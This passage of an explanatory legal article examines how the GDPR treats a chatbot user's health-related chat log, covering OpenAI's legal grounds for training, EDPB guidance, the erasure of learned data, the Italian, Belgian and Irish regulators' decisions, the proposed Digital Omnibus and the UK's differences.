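| Uses it to personalise ads | Consent | The same consent, if it is explicit and covers health |
| Uses the current chat to choose a generic ad | Legitimate interests | Explicit consent, unless OpenAI's rule keeps ads out of the chat |
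| Checks it for fraud or abuse | A legal obligation or legitimate interests | None fits easily |
| Alerts a parent to a serious risk | Vital interests, among others | Vital interests, if the teenager can't legally consent |

OpenAI doesn't name an Article 9 exception for any of these uses. The European regulators' transparency guidelines say a company that processes special category data should name the exception it relies on, so the policy doesn't follow that guidance.

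The omission doesn't prove that OpenAI trains on health data unlawfully. The company writes that it may ask for consent for specific purposes, so it could request that consent on a separate screen. It might filter health messages out before training, or argue that the few it misses don't need an exception. Ruth can't tell from the policy which of these explanations, if any, is right.

OpenAI's reliance on legitimate interests also explains why it lets Ruth opt out of training instead of asking her to opt in. Consent would require her agreement first, but under legitimate interests the company can train on her data until she objects.

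#### When legitimate interests are enough

The EDPB accepted in December 2024 that a company can sometimes rely on legitimate interests to develop an AI model. The Irish regulator had asked for its view, and the answer, Opinion 28/2024, sets out a test with three steps. Here is how it might apply to Ruth's log:

1. **Is the interest legitimate?** It has to be lawful, real and clearly described. Making a chatbot's answers more accurate should pass.
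2. **Is the data necessary?** The company should ask whether it could reach the same goal with less personal data. It might train on chats from volunteers, or on invented ones.
3. **Do the user's interests outweigh the company's?** This depends on how sensitive the data is, what could go wrong, what safeguards the company uses and what users reasonably expect. Someone who pastes in a spreadsheet formula may expect the company to learn from it, but someone describing a bad night probably doesn't.

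The EDPB chose not to apply this test to special category data in its opinion, and only repeated that Article 9 bans the use of such data unless an exception applies. The opinion therefore gives OpenAI decent support for training on "he moved my deadline again", but much less for training on Ruth's dose.

#### Sensitive data that slips through

Companies that train on very large collections of text can't find every sensitive sentence in them. Their best argument comes from *GC and Others*, a 2019 case about Google's search results. The Court of Justice accepted that a search engine can't check every page for sensitive data in advance, and that its duties begin when someone asks it to remove a link.

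The EDPB's scraping guidelines say this ruling may help a company that collects sensitive data by accident. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the company would have to show that its activity is similar to a search engine's, that the sensitive data is incidental and residual, and that the amount is difficult or impossible to assess. The regulators want each case analysed individually.

Law firms read the same guidelines differently. Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* stresses that processing leftover sensitive data without an Article 9 ground isn't necessarily unlawful. Alston & Bird's *EU regulators outline GDPR requirements for AI web scraping* stresses that the ban applies even to data the company never meant to collect, though it accepts that the company may be able to justify having it.

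The argument is weaker for chats than for scraped websites. A company that copies a billion web pages has no practical way to ask everyone mentioned on them. Ruth has an account with OpenAI, so the company can ask her on screen, and it already knows that millions of people ask ChatGPT about health.

### What Ruth can ask for

The GDPR gives her several rights, which she can use free of charge. OpenAI accepts requests through account settings, its privacy portal and email.

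When a company collects a user's data, it must tell her why it wants the data, which legal grounds it relies on, who will receive the data and how long it will keep it.

**Access.** Ruth can ask for a copy of everything OpenAI holds about her, including its saved memories, its estimate of her age and any label its safety software has attached to her account. She can also ask who received her data. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a company normally has to name the recipients, so she could learn which firms supplied the people who read her chats. If she sent the request today, 5 December 2026, OpenAI would have until 5 January to answer, or until 5 March if the request was complex and it told her why it needed more time.

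She can object to OpenAI training on her data for reasons connected with her own situation, because the company relies on legitimate interests for training. It then has to stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. Turning off training in OpenAI's settings is easier, because she doesn't have to give a reason. If she objects to direct marketing, the company must always stop using her data for that purpose.

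A user can have her data erased if she withdraws her consent, if she successfully objects to its use, or if the company never had lawful grounds to use it. If OpenAI trained on her health data without an Article 9 exception, she could use that last ground to have any copy kept for training erased, unless the copy was truly anonymous. The company can refuse if it needs the data to meet a legal duty or for a legal claim.

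She can complain to a regulator, which can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. She can also sue for compensation, including for distress. The Court of Justice requires proof of actual harm but sets no minimum level of seriousness. This is an advantage over HIPAA, which gives her no right to sue, and over Washington's law, under which she can't sue for distress alone.

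One protection requires no action from Ruth. Before a company processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk, it has to write a data protection impact assessment, which describes the plan, the risks and the measures to reduce them. The GDPR lists large-scale use of health data as an example of such processing. If the company can't reduce a high risk, it has to consult the regulator before it starts. It doesn't have to publish the assessment, so Ruth will probably never see it.

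#### Erasing something a model has learned

Deleting Ruth's chats doesn't remove what a model has learned from them, and regulators disagree about whether the right to erasure applies to the model.

Hamburg's regulator argued in July 2024 that a language model doesn't contain personal data, because it stores fragments of words and the relationships between them. On that view, Ruth's rights cover the company's stored chats and the chatbot's answers, but not the model. The EDPB took a stricter view in Opinion 28/2024. It said a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of getting that data out, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant, and that regulators have to judge each model separately.

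The EDPB said a regulator could order a company that trained a model unlawfully to retrain the model or even delete it. A regulator would be reluctant to do that over one log, because millions of people may depend on the model. A filter on the chatbot's answers is a more likely remedy. OpenAI promises only to consider requests to correct or remove inaccurate information about a person in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models".

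Ruth's right to object is therefore most useful before training starts. In a joint opinion of February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommended telling people about the right early enough to use it, because removing data that a model has retained may be technically difficult.

### What regulators have done

European regulators have acted against several chatbot companies. The amounts have been modest, and one of the largest fines has not survived.

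| Regulator and company | Main complaint | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, Replika (2025) | No valid legal ground, a poor privacy notice and no age checks | €5 million fine |
| Italy, OpenAI (2024) | No adequate legal ground for training, poor transparency and an unreported breach | €15 million fine, reportedly annulled in 2026 |
| Belgium, an unnamed chatbot app (2026) | No explicit consent to train on sensitive chats | Reprimand, and four months to comply |
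| Ireland, several technology companies (2026) | Plans to train on private messages | Commitments not to do so |

#### Italy

Replika is a companion chatbot that its American developer, Luka, marketed partly as a way to feel better. Italy's regulator, the Garante, blocked it from using Italians' data in February 2023 and fined Luka in April 2025. Luka said children couldn't use the app, but it had no system for checking ages. The Garante also opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained its model. The case is the closest of the four to Ruth's, because people used the product to talk about their feelings.

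The Garante also blocked ChatGPT for about a month in the spring of 2023. It later fined OpenAI €15 million for several failings, including not telling the regulator about a March 2023 fault that showed some users the titles of other people's chats. Constantin reports that €9 million of the fine was for processing data without an adequate legal basis. The Garante also ordered OpenAI to pay for a six-month public information campaign.

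OpenAI appealed, calling the fine disproportionate and saying it was nearly 20 times the company's revenue in Italy during the relevant period. A court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and reportedly annulled it a year later, so the fine is a poor guide to what the law now allows.

#### Belgium

The Belgian decision is the most direct answer to the question about training. It followed a complaint about an app that lets people create their own chatbots. The regulator, the Autorité de protection des données (APD), published it on 17 November 2026 in *L’APD ordonne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD* ("The APD orders a 'Chatbot' application to comply with the GDPR").

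The regulator accepted that the company could train its model on ordinary conversations under legitimate interests, because users could reasonably expect it and the company had safeguards. For sensitive conversations, including messages from which someone could infer facts about a person's health, it required explicit consent, which the company didn't have. The regulator also found that the company had not told users clearly enough what it did with such data.

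If the company misses the deadline, it will owe €1,000 a day for each of two failings, or about €60,000 a month. Anyone involved in the case has 30 days to appeal, so the decision may not be final. It binds only that company, and other regulators could disagree with it. But OpenAI lists the same legal ground for training that this company relied on, and under the Belgian reasoning it would need Ruth's explicit consent before training on her log.

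The decision is hard to carry out because a company has to recognise sensitive messages before it can treat them differently. It could ask every user for explicit consent, or use software to remove health messages and accept that it will miss some. Asking everyone is legally safer but would probably leave the company with less training data.

#### Ireland

OpenAI Ireland is responsible for the data of ChatGPT users in the EEA and Switzerland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission takes the lead on most EEA complaints about the company.

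The Data Protection Commission does much of its work before a product launches. Its report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, published in September 2026, describes its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025. Companies voluntarily bring the Commission their plans, and it tries to find serious risks while they can still change the design. This supervision is separate from its formal inquiries, which can lead to fines.

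The Data Protection Commission reports in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026) that several companies had planned to train on data that AI agents extract from people's private messages. It told them this would break the GDPR, and they have committed not to do it. The other people in those conversations would probably never have known about the agent.

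The Commission also warned that companies may not train on special category data unless they fully comply with the GDPR. Several companies have promised not to use such data for training. This could protect Ruth if she connects an email account containing messages from her pharmacy. The statement is less clear about health details that she types into a chat. It also doesn't name the companies, so she can't check whether OpenAI made the promise.

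Negotiation like this can stop a practice before it starts, while a fine comes years later and a court may cancel it. But users have to trust commitments they can't read. The Commission says it will take further action if companies break them. In 2024 it asked Ireland's High Court to stop X from training its chatbot Grok on European users' posts, and X agreed to stop using the data in question.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

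In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that it said would simplify the EU's digital rules. The part that delayed deadlines in the AI Act is in force, but the part that would amend the GDPR is not.

National governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Most of this table relies on the detailed account of the text in Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

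| Subject | GDPR today | The governments' position |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ordinary personal data | Legitimate interests can be enough, after a case-by-case test | A new Article 88bis would write this into the law |
| Training on health data | The company needs an Article 9 exception | A new exception would cover incidental, leftover data |
| Data under a code instead of a name | Whether it is personal data for an outside recipient depends on court rulings | It would not be, if that recipient can't identify the person |
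| Reporting a breach to the regulator | Within 72 hours, unless a risk is unlikely | Within 96 hours, and only if the risk is high |

The health exception matters most to Ruth. A company couldn't rely on it after gathering health data on purpose. If the company found such data in its training material, it would have to delete the data or, if deletion wasn't technically possible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from other companies.

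The exception seems to cover a company that filters health messages out of its training data and misses three of Ruth's entries. It shouldn't cover a company that keeps health conversations to make its chatbot better at answering health questions, which is the reason OpenAI gave for its November change to ChatGPT's health feature. A company that trains on everything is harder to classify, because it could say it isn't looking for health data but would know the training data included a large amount of it.

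The rule on coded data could also reduce her protection. If OpenAI gave a contractor her entries with a code in place of her name, the contractor might not have to treat them as personal data. But Cornelißen notes that the GDPR would always apply to anyone who processes data on another company's behalf. That should include most reviewers. The change would matter more if a company sold coded chats to an independent buyer.

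The Commission had wanted to go further and change the definition of personal data. In *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the EDPB and EDPS strongly urged lawmakers to refuse, because the change would greatly narrow what the GDPR protects. The governments kept the existing definition.

#### The arguments for and against

Supporters of the bill say companies need clearer rules. The law firm Osborne Clarke welcomes the AI provisions because they would add certainty where the current rules are hard to apply. Stroebele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Aura Salla, a conservative member of the European Parliament helping to steer the bill, argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. Supporters can also point out that removing every sensitive sentence from a huge collection is impossible, so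 a strict ban either stops training or goes unenforced.

Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat who shares the task with Salla, doesn't believe that weakening data protection will make Europe more competitive. Several governments objected to a special rule for one technology, because the GDPR otherwise treats all technologies the same way. Latvia warned in comments published by the Council of the EU that an exception for AI alone could fragment the law.

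The regulators support the aim of an exception for leftover sensitive data, but want a clearer scope and safeguards that last for a model's whole life. They consider the clause on legitimate interests unnecessary because Opinion 28/2024 already allows companies to use that ground.

The harshest criticism comes from noyb, a campaign group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems. In *EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” for AI companies* (2026), noyb says the new clause would make almost any use of personal data for AI lawful, including the use of old chats. It is right that the safeguards in the clause mostly repeat rights people already have. But it seems to overstate the change, since Cornelißen reports that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people affected. Noyb also lists Germany as a supporter, but according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training,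 weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Germany voted against the text, along with Austria and Estonia, although it had been pushing for looser data protection rules in other respects.

In October the governments accepted the clause that they had opposed in a compromise text of April 2026, which Agence Europe described in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Parliament has more than 1,500 amendments to consider and expects to settle its position in February 2027. Negotiations between Parliament, the governments and the Commission can start only after that, so the current GDPR will apply to Ruth's log for some time.

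### If Ruth lived in London

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law when it left the EU, including the ban on using health data without an exception. Ruth would have almost the same rights in London as in Dublin, but there are some differences:

- **The company and the regulator.** OpenAI's American company, not the Irish one, is responsible for the data of British users. Ruth would complain to the UK's own regulator, and the Irish commitments wouldn't automatically protect her.
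- **Inferred health data.** British courts don't have to follow EU rulings made after 2020, which include all three on inference. The UK regulator's guidance has given more weight to how certain an inference is and whether the company means to draw it. A single "4/10, five hours" is therefore less likely to count as health data.
- **Safety checks.** UK law has a specific condition for using sensitive data to protect people at risk. A 2025 act also lets companies rely on certain purposes, including protecting vulnerable people, without the usual weighing of interests. A company that scans chats for signs of suicide has a clearer legal basis there than in the EU, though it still has to meet the conditions.

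ChatGPT Health was not available in the EEA, Switzerland or the UK when OpenAI launched it in January 2026, and the wider release in July was for American users. Europeans can still type a diagnosis into an ordinary chat or upload a blood test, but they don't get OpenAI's promise not to train on connected records, so the ordinary training setting matters more for them.
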